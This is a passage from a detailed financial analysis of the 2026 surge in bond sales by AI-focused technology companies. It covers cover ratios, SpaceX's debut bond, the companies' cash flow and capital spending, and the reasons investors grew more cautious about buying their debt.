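The average cover ratio can vary a lot with the method of averaging. Suppose a company receives $6 billion of orders for $1 billion of five-year bonds, and $8 billion of orders for $4 billion of thirty-year bonds. The cover ratios are 6 and 2, so their simple average is 4, but total orders divided by total bonds is 2.8. Real sales have similar gaps between tranches. For example, SpaceX's five-year bonds were much more popular than its longest ones. News reports usually give orders only for a whole sale, so outsiders can't recalculate Apollo's average from them.

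The cover ratio also depends on which companies are counted as hyperscalers, and Apollo doesn't always use the same group. *Monitoring the AI Trade* (Slok, Shah and Galwankar, 2026), a set of charts from the same month, includes Oracle with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in hyperscalers' capital expenditure but leaves it out of their spreads. If the cover-ratio series also left Oracle out, the February figure would depend mainly on Alphabet. Including bonds in other currencies would change the ratio too. IFR reported $158 billion of demand for Amazon's March bonds in dollars and euros together. Subtracting the dollar orders leaves between $32 billion and $39 billion for about $17 billion of euro bonds, a ratio of roughly 2, well below that of the dollar bonds.

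The July figure probably reflects only Amazon's sale, because Amazon was the only company in the table to sell dollar bonds that month before Slok published his note on 15 July. A figure below 2 is also consistent with Amazon's final ratio of 1.6. Unless Apollo included smaller sales or other currencies, its July point covers eight tranches that one company sold on one day, which is a narrower sample than a monthly chart suggests.

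A rough estimate suggests that the February figure could also come from final orders. Peak orders for Oracle's and Alphabet's bonds were 5.1 times the amount sold. If those orders had then fallen 6%, as Amazon's did in March, the final ratio would have been 4.8, close to Apollo's "nearly 5x". In that case, Apollo's figures would be comparable. If its February figure came from peak orders instead, the series overstates the fall, but the ratio based on peak orders still fell by half.

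Apollo has a commercial interest in Slok's conclusion because it sells private credit, meaning loans and other debt that investment firms arrange directly with companies. Private credit competes with public bonds for borrowers, so a company that expects to pay wider spreads in the bond market has more reason to consider borrowing through Apollo. Slok's conclusion is therefore worth checking, but the order totals that people involved in the sales gave reporters, and the spreads the companies paid, also show demand weakening.

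### The rest of the investment-grade market

The ratio for other companies hardly fell, judging by the half-point dip that Ma reported for investment-grade bonds as a whole, so investors do not seem to have become less interested in corporate bonds generally. Bloomberg's figures are consistent with Ma's. Its average for the year so far was 4.1 on the day of Amazon's March sale and still about 4 in late June and early July, though such an average can miss a recent fall because it includes the earlier months.

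Part of the half-point decline may come from the technology companies. By 金融界's count, the six companies in the table had sold nearly 15% of all US investment-grade bonds in 2026. If the average weights deals by size, a three-point fall in the ratio for 15% of the market lowers the overall ratio by about 0.45, so the ratio for other borrowers could have stayed almost unchanged. If the average counts every deal equally, a few huge sales would barely affect it, and other borrowers must have lost some orders too. Neither Ma nor Apollo says how the average is weighted.

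The large technology companies went from attracting more orders per dollar of bonds offered than the average investment-grade borrower to attracting fewer. Pressures that affected all borrowers, such as rising Treasury yields and war, can explain only a small part of that change.

### SpaceX's bond and its order book

SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June and sold its first investment-grade bonds on 23 June. It needed most of the $25 billion it raised from the bonds to replace a $20 billion bridge loan, a temporary loan that covers a company until it arranges longer-term funding. The loan was due in September 2027 (The Business Times, *SpaceX bankers prepare for bond sale of at least US$20 billion*, 2026). SpaceX had used it to pay off expensive junk debt inherited from the social network X and the AI developer xAI (Stanciuc, *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale*, 2026).

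Lenders had reasons to both trust and doubt SpaceX. It held more than $100 billion in cash after its share sale, and all three major rating agencies placed it in the BBB tier, above junk. But S&P expected it to spend more cash than it earned until 2030. *IPO后又天量发债“惹毛”市场，SpaceX债券直逼“垃圾级”，跌速之快让交易员惊讶* reported that the company had lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.7 billion. The rating agency Fitch called its dependence on Elon Musk a "key rating constraint". SpaceX's shares had also just lost more than $600 billion in value in three days.

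Even so, orders climbed to almost $90 billion, which let the banks cut the spread on the longest bond, due in 2056, by about 25 basis points to 175. Final orders were $73 billion. The ten-year bond paid 140 basis points over Treasuries, about 40 more than the average for companies with similar ratings, so SpaceX had to offer extra yield despite the demand. Demand was strongest for the five-year bond and fell most for the 20- and 30-year bonds as the banks cut the spreads.

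By late Thursday 25 June, two days after the sale, buyers of the bonds had a combined paper loss of about $305 million relative to Treasuries (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). One large dealer was quoting the 2056 bond at a spread up to 28 basis points wider than at the sale, enough to cancel the whole reduction the banks had won. At that spread, the bond's price would have fallen by about 3.5%, more than six months of interest. Traders could not recall another recent deal whose spread had widened so sharply. The spread on Nvidia's long bonds, sold a week earlier, had widened by only about 8 basis points.

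By Friday the loss had reached about $400 million, according to 鲍. Spreads were 193 basis points on the 2046 bond and 201 on the 2056 bond, against an average of 167 for bonds rated BB, the highest category of junk. This comparison makes SpaceX look somewhat worse than it was, because junk bonds usually mature within about ten years and longer bonds tend to have wider spreads whoever issues them. SpaceX's ten-year bond is a fairer match, and its spread of just above 160 basis points was slightly below the BB average. That gap was very small for a company with an investment-grade rating. In mid-July Ma wrote that SpaceX's debt was trading at levels comparable to junk bonds.

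Traders blamed much of the early fall on investors who had never planned to keep the bonds. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported that several market participants believed a significant share of orders came from hedge funds hoping to resell quickly at a profit. Bonds with $90 billion of orders look likely to rise in price on their first day, because many investors seem unable to buy as much as they want. This can attract more orders from investors who plan to resell. If there are enough of them, the order book overstates demand for the bonds, and few buyers are left once trading starts.

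The timing supports this account. SpaceX's shares were fairly stable after the bond sale, so there was no obvious bad news about the company behind such a rapid fall. But quick reselling is usually over within days, and it can't easily explain why the bonds were still trading near junk levels three weeks later. Investors also seem to have judged the price too high for the risk. Mark Dowding of RBC BlueBay, quoted by 鲍, thought bondholders had concluded that the company would need to borrow much more before it became profitable. In *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX's debt*, Hoffman (2026) reported that SpaceX did return for $40 billion of private credit in October, and that the most expensive part cost up to 8.75%, compared with 6.65% on the 2056 bond.

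Investors who had just lost money trying to resell SpaceX's bonds had good reason to order less, or nothing, in Amazon's sale two weeks later. That would lower Amazon's cover ratio even if insurers and pension funds ordered as much as before. Nobody has published how much of SpaceX's order book came from short-term buyers. If they placed a third of the final orders, SpaceX's cover ratio without them would have been about 1.9 instead of 2.9, not far above Amazon's 1.6.

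## Why companies with large profits needed to borrow

SpaceX had lost money in the year before it sold bonds, but Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were all profitable. Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the three months to September 2026 but spent $9.1 billion more cash than its business brought in, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

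Both figures are correct, because a purchase reduces cash flow and profit at different times. When Alphabet buys a server, the cash leaves quickly, but its accountants spread the cost over the years they expect the company to use it. Only each year's share of the cost, called depreciation, reduces that year's profit. In the September quarter, Alphabet paid $51.4 billion for property and equipment, $43 billion more than the $8.4 billion of depreciation deducted from its profit.

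Spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment is capital expenditure, or capex. Operating cash flow is the cash a company collects from customers minus what it pays for wages, electricity, tax and other running costs. Two sums then give the amount a company has to find elsewhere:

free cash flow = operating cash flow − capital expenditure

funding gap = dividends + share buybacks + debt repayments − free cash flow

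A company with a funding gap can spend its cash reserves, borrow or sell new shares. It can also shrink the gap by building less or stopping buybacks. Alphabet bought back no shares in the September quarter.

### Amazon's cash flow

When Amazon sold bonds on 7 July, its latest published accounts covered the twelve months to March 2026. Operating cash flow had risen by 30% in a year to $148.5 billion, but purchases of property and equipment had risen by $59.3 billion. Gerut reported that this left free cash flow of $1.2 billion, down from $25.9 billion. The table also includes the September figures from Amazon's (2026) third-quarter results. Capex here is operating cash flow minus free cash flow.

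| Twelve months to | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $113.9 billion | $88.0 billion | $25.9 billion |
| September 2025 | $130.7 billion | $115.9 billion | $14.8 billion |
| March 2026 | $148.5 billion | $147.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |

Over these eighteen months operating cash flow grew by almost half, while capex more than doubled. Sales at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, grew by 39% in the latest quarter, the fastest rate in nearly five years.

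In February 2026 Amazon announced capex of about $200 billion for the year. To pay for that from operations alone, it needed operating cash flow to rise by more than a third from the March level by December, and even then it would have had nothing left to repay old debt. By September operating cash flow had risen 13%. In late July, after the bond sale, chief executive Andy Jassy had raised planned capex to $220 billion, compared with $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

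Capex of $220 billion and operating cash flow of $168.3 billion would leave Amazon about $52 billion short, before any debt repayments. Amazon had already sold $92 billion of bonds by 7 July, far more than one year's shortfall. It had said that some of the money would repay debt, and some was probably for 2027, when it expects capex to increase significantly. Jassy told analysts in October that Amazon could afford the program, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, 鲍's report for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. Amazon's shares still fell 7% in after-hours trading that day, which D'Innocenzio attributed partly to investors' worries about how much cash it was using.

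### The latest quarter at all five companies

Four of the five hyperscalers, all except Microsoft, had negative free cash flow in their latest results. Meta's figures in the table come from *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), and Alphabet's plan comes from *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). The Microsoft figures come from *微软，业绩全面超预期* (财联社, 2026) and the forecast in *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026). Oracle's quarterly figures come from *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (凤凰网科技, 2026), and its plan comes from *甲骨文电话会* (龙).

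| Company | Capex, latest quarter | A year earlier | Free cash flow | Capex plan for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | – | −$42.4 billion (twelve months) | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $24.0 billion | −$9.1 billion | $200 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $35 billion | positive | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $19.4 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
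| Oracle | $28.5 billion | $8.5 billion | −$5.4 billion | $90–95 billion |

Small differences between the companies' figures mean little because they cover different periods and define capex differently. Oracle's quarter ended in August and the others' in September. The definitions differ mainly in how they treat finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants record much like purchases on credit. Microsoft includes the assets it obtains through these leases, although it pays for them over several years. Meta includes the lease payments that reduce what it owes (EconoTimes, *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains*, 2026).

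Alphabet's operating profit rose by 30% from a year earlier, but its operating cash flow, which is measured before capex, fell by 13%. Rijo traced most of the difference to money tied up in the business, including unsold stock and bills customers hadn't yet paid. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September, probably because it had begun selling complete systems built around its own AI chips.

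Alphabet raised $41 billion in the quarter to cover its $9.1 billion shortfall, with $28.7 billion coming from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares. Like Amazon, it was raising money well before it needed it. Rijo calculated that Alphabet has to spend another $63–73 billion in the last quarter of 2026 to meet its plan, and Gerut reported that the company expects capex of $300 billion in 2027.

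Meta's free cash flow was $12.7 billion lower than a year earlier. Its capex rose by $15.5 billion, more than enough to account for the fall. A $10 billion charge for a recent settlement with US states over young people's safety also cut operating profit sharply, but Meta will pay the states over about ten years.

Oracle is the most stretched, having spent $28.5 billion on capex in a quarter when its total revenue was $19.35 billion. If it calculates free cash flow in the usual way, its operating cash flow was about $23 billion, which also exceeds its revenue. This can happen when customers pay in advance, and Oracle's management told analysts that some of its customers do, while others supply their own hardware. These arrangements may also explain why Oracle expects its net cash spending to stay below $70 billion for the year, although it plans at least $90 billion of capex. Without them,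 it would have needed to borrow considerably more.

### Why Microsoft could wait

Microsoft built heavily but stayed out of the bond market, mainly because it was so profitable. Its capex equaled 49% of revenue in the September quarter, compared with 38% at Amazon, 40% at Alphabet, 54% at Meta and more than 100% at Oracle. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show an operating profit of $45.9 billion on revenue of $92.3 billion. That 50% margin, compared with 32% at Alphabet and 14% at Amazon, gave Microsoft more cash to build with from each dollar of sales.

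Microsoft's capex had also grown more slowly, by 30% in a year, while Alphabet's had more than doubled. Revenue from earlier data centers therefore had more time to catch up with the cost of new ones. Leasing also let Microsoft put off some payments, although leases made up a smaller share of its capex in this quarter.

Microsoft's profits had let it choose when to borrow, and it even returned $10.2 billion to shareholders in dividends and buybacks during the quarter. But its finances were tightening. It expected capex to exceed $50 billion in the following quarter, and by early December it too had gone back to the bond market, as Atkins reported.

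### Paying before earning

Jassy told analysts in April that Amazon pays for its data centers six months to two years before it can profit from them. He added that the faster AWS grows, the more it has to spend in the short term.

Suppose a data center costs $10 billion, and the company pays for it a year before it opens. Once open, it brings in $3 billion in cash each year, net of running costs. A company that builds one every year is $10 billion short in the first year and $7 billion short in the second. By the fifth year, four open data centers bring in $12 billion, enough to pay for the next one with $2 billion left over.

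If the company instead doubles the number of data centers it builds each year, it is again $10 billion short in the first year, but the shortfall grows to $17 billion in the second and $31 billion in the third. In the fifth year it pays for sixteen new data centers while fifteen are earning, and it is $115 billion short. Each data center is as profitable as in the first case, and the company runs out of cash only because construction spending grows faster than the income from finished data centers.

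Negative free cash flow is therefore weak evidence that an investment is bad, but it isn't evidence that the investment is good. If each data center earned $1.5 billion a year and its equipment lasted only five years, it would never recover its cost. Yet the company's cash flow would be the same in the first year as if the data centers were profitable, and only slightly worse in the second. Lenders have to commit their money before they can see whether the data centers will recover their cost.

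How much the companies need to borrow depends heavily on how long their chips remain useful. About three quarters of Microsoft's capex in the September quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, compared with half in the same quarter a year earlier. Chips start earning sooner than land and empty buildings, but the company also has to replace them sooner. Oracle told analysts that customers had renewed or taken over every expiring contract for AI chips in its August quarter at prices 20% above the original ones, although most of the chips were at least four years old. This suggests that older chips can remain useful, but Oracle has an obvious interest in reassuring investors, and prices during a shortage may not last.

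Signed contracts make future revenue more certain but don't bring it in much sooner. At the end of August, Oracle had $664 billion of future revenue under contract and expected to earn about half of it within three years. That averages roughly $110 billion a year, more than the $90 billion of total revenue it forecast for the current financial year. To earn it, Oracle still had to build much of the capacity, and its customers had to remain able to pay.

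### Reconciling the totals for 2026

The published totals for 2026 cover different borrowers, currencies and parts of the year. The table includes company totals from *Who pays for the AI revolution?* by Brill (2026), who runs investment-grade portfolios at the investment firm Invesco. The Goldman Sachs figure follows from a forecast in KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, a Reuters article from September. Reuters also reported the Bank of England's estimate in late November.

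| Count | Period | Total | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | January to early July | $194 billion | hyperscalers |
| Bank of America | January to early July | $270 billion | all AI-related companies |
| Brill | 2026, published 30 November | about $229 billion | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle |
| Goldman Sachs | whole year, expected in September | about $262 billion | hyperscalers |
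| Bank of England | whole year, expected in November | over $300 billion | largest cloud companies |

Bank of America's $194 billion figure must include bonds in foreign currencies. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had raised $132 billion from their large dollar bond sales by 7 July, which leaves $62 billion. Brill's figures for foreign-currency bonds, about $36 billion for Amazon and $35 billion for Alphabet, are large enough to explain the difference. Counting only dollar bonds therefore misses almost a third of what these companies borrowed.

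The wider total of $270 billion includes $76 billion from other AI-related borrowers. If Bank of America counts both Nvidia and SpaceX, the bonds they sold in June would account for $50 billion of that $76 billion.

Brill's figures add up to $158 billion in dollars and about $71 billion in other currencies. They appeared on 30 November but seem to predate that month's bond sales. The combined total is $35 billion higher than Bank of America's in July. Alphabet's August sale accounts for $25 billion of the increase, and Amazon's sterling sale in September probably accounts for most of the rest. Brill's totals for Meta and Oracle are $25 billion each, which matches the single dollar-bond sale each company had made by the end of April.

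Goldman Sachs expected hyperscalers to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, 60% more than in 2026, which implies about $262 billion for 2026. The Bank of England's later figure for 2026 is at least $38 billion higher. It may include more companies, but analysts also had two more months of borrowing data by then. If it covers the same four companies as Brill's figure, they would have to sell more than $70 billion of bonds between his cutoff and the end of December to reach it.

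These sums are large even in relation to capex. Apollo's *How AI-Related Funding Will Reshape Credit Markets*, from December 2025, illustrated the possible effect on the bond market by assuming that hyperscalers would borrow 20% of their capex there. By October, analysts expected capex of $790 billion for 2026, and Brill's $229 billion is about 29% of that. Part of the money will pay for spending in later years or replace old debt, so this borrowing may have covered less than 29% of 2026 capex.

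### Forecasts for 2027 and beyond

Capex forecasts had risen throughout the year. In February, *Putting the total amount of hyperscaler capex into perspective* (Slok, Shah and Galwankar, 2026) forecast that the five companies would spend $646 billion in 2026. The October figure of $790 billion comes from Melissa Otto of S&P Global, quoted in Gerut's article on Meta's results, who expected a further rise to $1.2 trillion in 2027. Otto's group of companies may be slightly different, but the five companies' own plans add up to about $820 billion, which includes some Microsoft and Oracle spending that will take place in 2027.

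Brill expects hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach a low of about −$200 billion in 2027 and to turn positive again by 2029. If so, their need to borrow could begin to fall in 2028. He assumes capex will grow more slowly while the data centers already built bring in more cash.

Goldman Sachs's $420 billion forecast for 2027 is more than twice the shortfall Brill forecast, but the two are compatible. Goldman's figure is for gross issuance, so it includes bonds that only replace maturing ones. The companies also have to pay for any dividends and buybacks, and may raise money early for 2028. In addition, a combined cash flow figure subtracts some companies' surpluses from others' shortfalls. If Microsoft has $20 billion left over and Amazon is $60 billion short, the combined shortfall is $40 billion, but Amazon still needs $60 billion.

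According to Apollo's *Hyperscaler Credit Rests on One Consensus Assumption*, the case for lending to hyperscalers depends on their operating cash flow rising from $600 billion to $2 trillion. If the $600 billion was the figure for 2025 and it grows by 30% a year, operating cash flow would reach about $1.01 trillion in 2027 and pass $2 trillion in 2030. The 30% is the rate Brill gives for growth in the companies' earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization between 2026 and 2029. With Otto's $1.2 trillion of capex, this rough calculation gives a 2027 shortfall of about $190 billion, close to Brill's forecast.

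If operating cash flow grows by 20% a year instead, it reaches only $864 billion in 2027 and doesn't pass $2 trillion until 2032. The shortfall in 2027 is then $336 billion, almost $150 billion more than at the faster growth rate, even though 20% a year is very good growth by most standards.

The companies have already promised to spend much of the money, which limits how far they can respond by building less. Alphabet's September accounts listed $1.08 trillion of commitments, some extending beyond 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

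## Why investors with cash to spend ordered less

Bond investors knew from the hyperscalers' spending plans that the companies would soon need to borrow again. Portfolio managers who explained their caution to reporters talked about how much of each company's debt they already held and what its next bonds might pay. Most said they did not expect a hyperscaler to default.

### Limits on exposure to one company

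Many funds and insurers cap the share of their money they may lend to any one company, to limit the damage from a single default. Suppose a $10 billion fund has a cap of 2%, or $200 million per company. The fund owns $60 million of a company's bonds and buys another $50 million at each of that company's next two sales, bringing its holding to $160 million. At the third sale it can buy at most $40 million, even if its manager wants to buy more.

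A fund regains room under the cap slowly, because a thirty-year bond counts toward the cap for as long as the fund owns it, and each $100 million of new money from savers raises the cap by only $2 million.

Other debt can count toward the same cap. Technology companies also pay for data centers through separate legal entities, called vehicles, which borrow in their own names with the parent company's backing. If the fund also owns $30 million of a vehicle's bonds, and its risk managers treat them as lending to the parent, it can buy only $10 million more of debt that counts toward the cap. Loren Moran, a portfolio manager at Wellington Management, told Reuters that some institutions were nearing their limits once they added up debt in this way, according to the September article on KSL.

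A fund near its cap also has to stop ordering more bonds than it wants, because a larger allocation than it expected could put it over the cap. It therefore cuts its order by more than it cuts its intended purchase.

Some investors may not have known how close they were to their limits. Voya's *Insurance Themes* (2026), a commentary from a firm that manages money for insurers, points out that one insurer could own Meta's shares, its bonds, a private loan to one of its data centers and debt secured on its chips. Four teams might hold these without knowing what the others held. Banks have limits too, and MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) suggests that they may be close to the most hyperscaler business they can support.

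The best numbers on large buyers come from a Goldman Sachs (2026) podcast recorded on 3 August. Zach Ablon, who runs the bank's credit sales desk, said that in the first quarter around 15 insurers would each order at least $50 million of the thirty-year bonds in a large AI-related sale. By the end of the second quarter, about half as many did. He mentioned concentration limits, the bonds' performance and the companies' rising capital expenditure as possible reasons. The large AI sales late in that quarter were by Nvidia and SpaceX, so some insurers may simply have avoided SpaceX's bonds because of its lower rating.

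JPMorgan strategists disagreed about the limits, writing that insurers were still far from their caps on the sector in mid-July, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026). A rough calculation supports them. American life insurers own about $3.4 trillion of corporate bonds, so a 2% cap per company would let them hold $68 billion of each hyperscaler's debt, or $340 billion across all five. Sage Advisory told Murugaboopathy that the hyperscalers' dollar debt came to a little over $360 billion, so life insurers would have to own nearly all of it to reach that total. Individual insurers may have stricter rules or larger holdings, but exposure limits can't easily explain why half of the big insurance orders disappeared.

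The limits may matter more later. Amanda Lynam, Goldman's head of credit strategy research, compared the hyperscalers with the three largest borrowers in the US investment-grade index, all banks. None has more than $175 billion of bonds in the index or makes up more than 2.3% of it. If investors would hold as much debt from each of the five hyperscalers, the market could take another $510 billion. She added that some clients find this estimate generous, because they already own far more technology shares than bank shares and count shares as well as bonds toward their exposure to AI. *The AI Buildout Is Expanding the Role of Private IG* (Slok 2026) estimates that the market has room for less than $1 trillion of debt from the whole AI industry through 2030. Slok works for Apollo, which has an interest in a low figure because it is a private lender.

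### A growing share of the index

A bond index usually weights each borrower by the market value of its bonds, so companies that borrow more make up more of the index. Slok (2026) found in *How Diversified Is Your Portfolio, Really?* that hyperscalers rose from 2.7% of the US investment-grade index in July 2025 to 4.8% in August 2026, and estimated that they could approach 10% by 2030. Hedgeweek's *AI debt boom raises concentration risks for passive bond investors* reports that the consultancy bfinance put their share close to 2.7% at the end of 2024, so nearly all of the increase since then seems to have come after July 2025.

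Index funds have to buy more of a company's bonds when its share of the index rises. Suppose one company accounts for $80 billion, or 1%, of the bonds in an $8 trillion index. If the company sells another $25 billion, its share rises to 1.3%. A $10 billion fund that tracks the index then needs about $131 million of the company's bonds instead of $100 million, whatever the fund's manager thinks of the price. This adds to demand for the new bonds, but only by a fixed amount.

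Active managers can choose how much hyperscaler debt to hold, although their clients usually compare them with the same index. A manager who kept 2.7% of a fund in hyperscaler bonds from July 2025 to August 2026 would have ended up with a share 2.1 percentage points below the index's, without selling anything. If hyperscaler bonds then returned 3% less than the rest of the index, a $10 billion fund would beat the index by about $6 million, or trail it by the same amount if they returned 3% more.

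A higher index weight therefore gives active managers who dislike straying from the index a reason to buy. But those who think the spread is too narrow, or who don't want their bonds to depend on AI as heavily as their shares do, can profit more from holding back. Lucas Baynes of Vanguard, which runs some of the largest index funds, was concerned about depending on AI in both bonds and shares. In the market commentary *Economics and markets*, Baynes (2026) called the extra yield for this concentration "thin", although he thought the companies were exceptionally strong borrowers.

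These sales also required many investors to raise their exposure to hyperscalers. The five hyperscalers sold $132 billion of bonds in the US market from January to July 2026, 11% of all new investment-grade bonds, according to Vanguard figures published in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. Total supply was therefore about $1.2 trillion. If investors had divided that sum according to August's index weights, they would have put about $58 billion into hyperscaler bonds. The other $74 billion had to come from investors willing to hold a larger share than before. In 2024, hyperscalers sold only 2% of new bonds, so hardly any investors had to increase their share.

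### Waiting for a better price

When a company borrows every few months, investors can skip one bond sale and buy at the next. Whether waiting pays depends on how much spread they give up in the meantime and how much the price might fall.

Price sensitivity is measured by duration, roughly the percentage by which a bond's price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. Amazon's thirty-year bond had a duration of about 14 when Amazon sold it in July, and its spread was 110 basis points. An investor who held Treasuries for six months instead would give up half a year's spread, or 55 basis points. The spread on Amazon's bonds then has to widen by only a few basis points to make up for it:

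break-even widening = spread × years waited / duration = 110 × 0.5 / 14 ≈ 4 basis points

For Amazon's five-year bond, with a spread of 55 basis points and a duration of just over 4, the answer is between 6 and 7. Waiting is therefore easiest to justify for the longest bonds, which hyperscalers sell in unusually large amounts.

The spread on Alphabet's forty-year bonds widened much more than that. TwentyFour Asset Management's *Record supply meets disciplined buyers* reports that Alphabet paid 95 basis points in February and 130 in August for bonds of similar maturity, while spreads in the wider market hardly changed. An investor with $100 million who held Treasuries between the two sales gave up about $475,000 of extra interest, but would then earn $350,000 more a year for forty years, making up the loss in about sixteen months.

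Two investors told GlobalCapital in July that frequent sales had removed the urgency to buy, and one of them said that buyers would wait for cheaper bonds. Lon Erickson of Thornburg Investment Management told Reuters in September that many investors preferred to keep money available in case spreads widened. In late November Brill wrote that his team at Invesco was saving cash for later because it expected prices to keep falling.

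John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, doubted that higher spreads would stop the companies borrowing and so end investors' wait. A company that expects AI to return 30% to 50% on its investment may not care about another half or full percentage point of interest, he argued in Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*. He thought the bonds might already be a good deal but would be "a better deal down the road".

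If enough investors wait, they help cause the wider spreads they expect. But this effect is limited, because once investors agree that a company's spread will soon widen by 20 basis points, few will buy until the company pays most of that increase immediately, and after that they have less to gain by waiting. Consistent with this, the median concession on hyperscaler sales rose from 2.25 basis points in 2025 to 12 in 2026, according to Murugaboopathy, although the 2026 figure relies heavily on Amazon's July sale.

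Investors who wait to buy can also lose out. Ablon could imagine hyperscaler bonds rallying if the companies slowed their spending, even while their suppliers' shares fell. An investor still holding cash would then have missed both the interest and the price gain.

Surprise sales make waiting more attractive. When a company publishes a borrowing plan and keeps to it, buyers know roughly when it will sell more bonds and can expect a quiet period when the price may recover. Without a plan, the next sale could come at any time. Nick Elfner, co-head of research at Breckinridge Capital Advisors, told Reuters that investors can prepare for large programs when managers give clear guidance. A surprise sale a few months after the last one, often at a wider spread, can damage confidence and raise the cost of later borrowing. Erickson attributed the extra spread on Meta's and Alphabet's bonds to expectations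 that they would keep borrowing, since investors can "digest so much, so fast".

A surprise sale also gives a fund with a cap less time to make room for the new bonds. If the manager had known in June that Amazon would sell bonds in July, the fund could have bought less elsewhere or sold some older Amazon bonds.

Oracle's and Amazon's experiences fit this explanation. Oracle's spreads fell when it announced its plan for the year in February, although its promise to raise equity also helped. Lynam thought a company could reassure investors by selling bonds in one quarter and promising not to sell more for the next few. Amazon gave no advance warning like Oracle's in July. It said on 7 July that it had met its dollar needs for the year, but investors were already deciding what to order.

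### Losses on earlier purchases

By mid-July many investors had lost money on hyperscaler bonds. Bloomberg calculated that about 79% of those sold since early 2025 were trading at a wider spread than on their first day. They had fallen by an average of 3.3 points, or $3.30 for each $100 of face value, and interest had covered only part of the loss. By 28 July, 78 of the 91 bonds from 2026 that Murugaboopathy could compare yielded more than when they were sold, with a median rise of about 22 basis points.

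The second measure includes the rise in Treasury yields, which hurt holders of almost every bond. GlobalCapital found that Amazon's new thirty- and forty-year bonds lost about 2% in their first two weeks, although their spreads barely widened. Bloomberg's comparison of spreads removes most of that effect and still shows that roughly four in five bonds had become cheaper relative to Treasuries.

Losses on earlier bonds reduce orders for new ones, even though a lower price gives the next buyer a higher yield. Investors who had hoped for a quick resale stop buying, and fund managers reporting poor returns may be reluctant to buy more of the same company's debt. Losses may also persuade cautious investors that the previous concession was too small. Jack Daley, a portfolio manager at TwentyFour Asset Management who had skipped many of the new bonds, told Bloomberg that they "can stay cheap if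 the supply continues".

These figures can't show how much the losses contributed to Amazon's weak order book on 7 July, because Bloomberg and Reuters both measured them after the sale, which had itself pushed spreads wider. SpaceX's bonds are better evidence because they fell in late June, before Amazon's sale. Elfner also said that a number of deals had traded poorly after pricing, but didn't name them. Investors had seen some losses before they placed their July orders, but probably fewer than the later totals suggest.

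### Long bonds and competition from Treasuries

Hyperscalers borrow heavily at long maturities, which relatively few investors need. Bonds maturing in more than fifteen years made up 41% of their 2025 and 2026 issuance, compared with 16% of the whole US corporate index, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026). Such bonds made up 36% of Amazon's July sale, or $9 billion. Ablon estimated that AI-related borrowers had sold 40% of all investment-grade bonds issued in 2026 with maturities of at least fifteen years.

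Long bonds were scarce at the start of the year. Ablon remembered clients waiting for companies to sell thirty-year debt, and Brill also described the shortage. Some of the enthusiasm in February may therefore have come from insurers and pension funds that had been unable to find long bonds. By summer they had many to choose from. Amazon had become the largest borrower in the index when weighted by duration, up from twentieth a year earlier.

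A thirty-year loan also requires more confidence in the borrower's future than a five-year one. Ablon pointed out that thirty years ago Amazon was an online bookseller. Its growth worked out well for lenders, but he thought clients found it easier to judge an AI company over three, five or ten years. His desk's order books had been stronger at those maturities for several months.

The US government was also selling long bonds to the same investors. Amazon's thirty-year bond yielded 6.1% in July, which implies that a Treasury of similar maturity yielded about 5%. An insurer that needed income for thirty years could get most of Amazon's yield from Treasuries, with no exposure to AI. TwentyFour put the government's deficit at more than 6% of GDP, so the insurer could also expect more Treasuries to come.

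But investors seem to have moved towards corporate bonds during 2026. BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* (2026), which uses the bank's data on investors' holdings, found that banks and broker-dealers had reduced their Treasuries by 12% and increased their investment-grade corporate bonds by 9%. Every group of investors had added corporate bonds except pension funds, endowments and similar owners. That exception matters because pension funds are among the natural buyers of thirty-year debt. Across the whole market, though, these figures don't suggest that Treasuries were drawing money away from companies.

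Orders for other hyperscalers' long bonds also held up. TwentyFour gives cover ratios on thirty-year bonds of 4.5 for Oracle in February, 3.6 for Meta in April and 4.6 for Alphabet in August, compared with 2.5 for Amazon in July and a market average of 2.98. BNY found that cover ratios on bonds maturing in twenty years or more had stayed firm all year, except in Amazon's July sale, where the ratio was as low as 1.4. The two Amazon figures probably differ because TwentyFour's is based on peak orders and BNY's on final orders, since they are close to the peak and final ratios for the whole sale.

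An excess of long bonds was probably not the main cause, because Alphabet did not struggle to attract orders a month later. It did have to pay a concession of more than 20 basis points on its long bonds, so the extra supply probably raised borrowing costs more than it reduced orders.

### Plenty of money for other borrowers

In September the insurance broker Aon borrowed $13.5 billion to buy a rival, USI. According to KSL, investors placed $65 billion of orders, about 4.8 times the amount borrowed, and the spread on the thirty-year bond fell by 35 basis points during the sale. In July, Amazon had cut the spread on its longest bond by only 20 basis points and lost a third of its orders. Moran said that other recent bonds for takeovers by insurance and drug companies had sold with little or no concession, because investors with cash wanted to lend it outside the AI boom.

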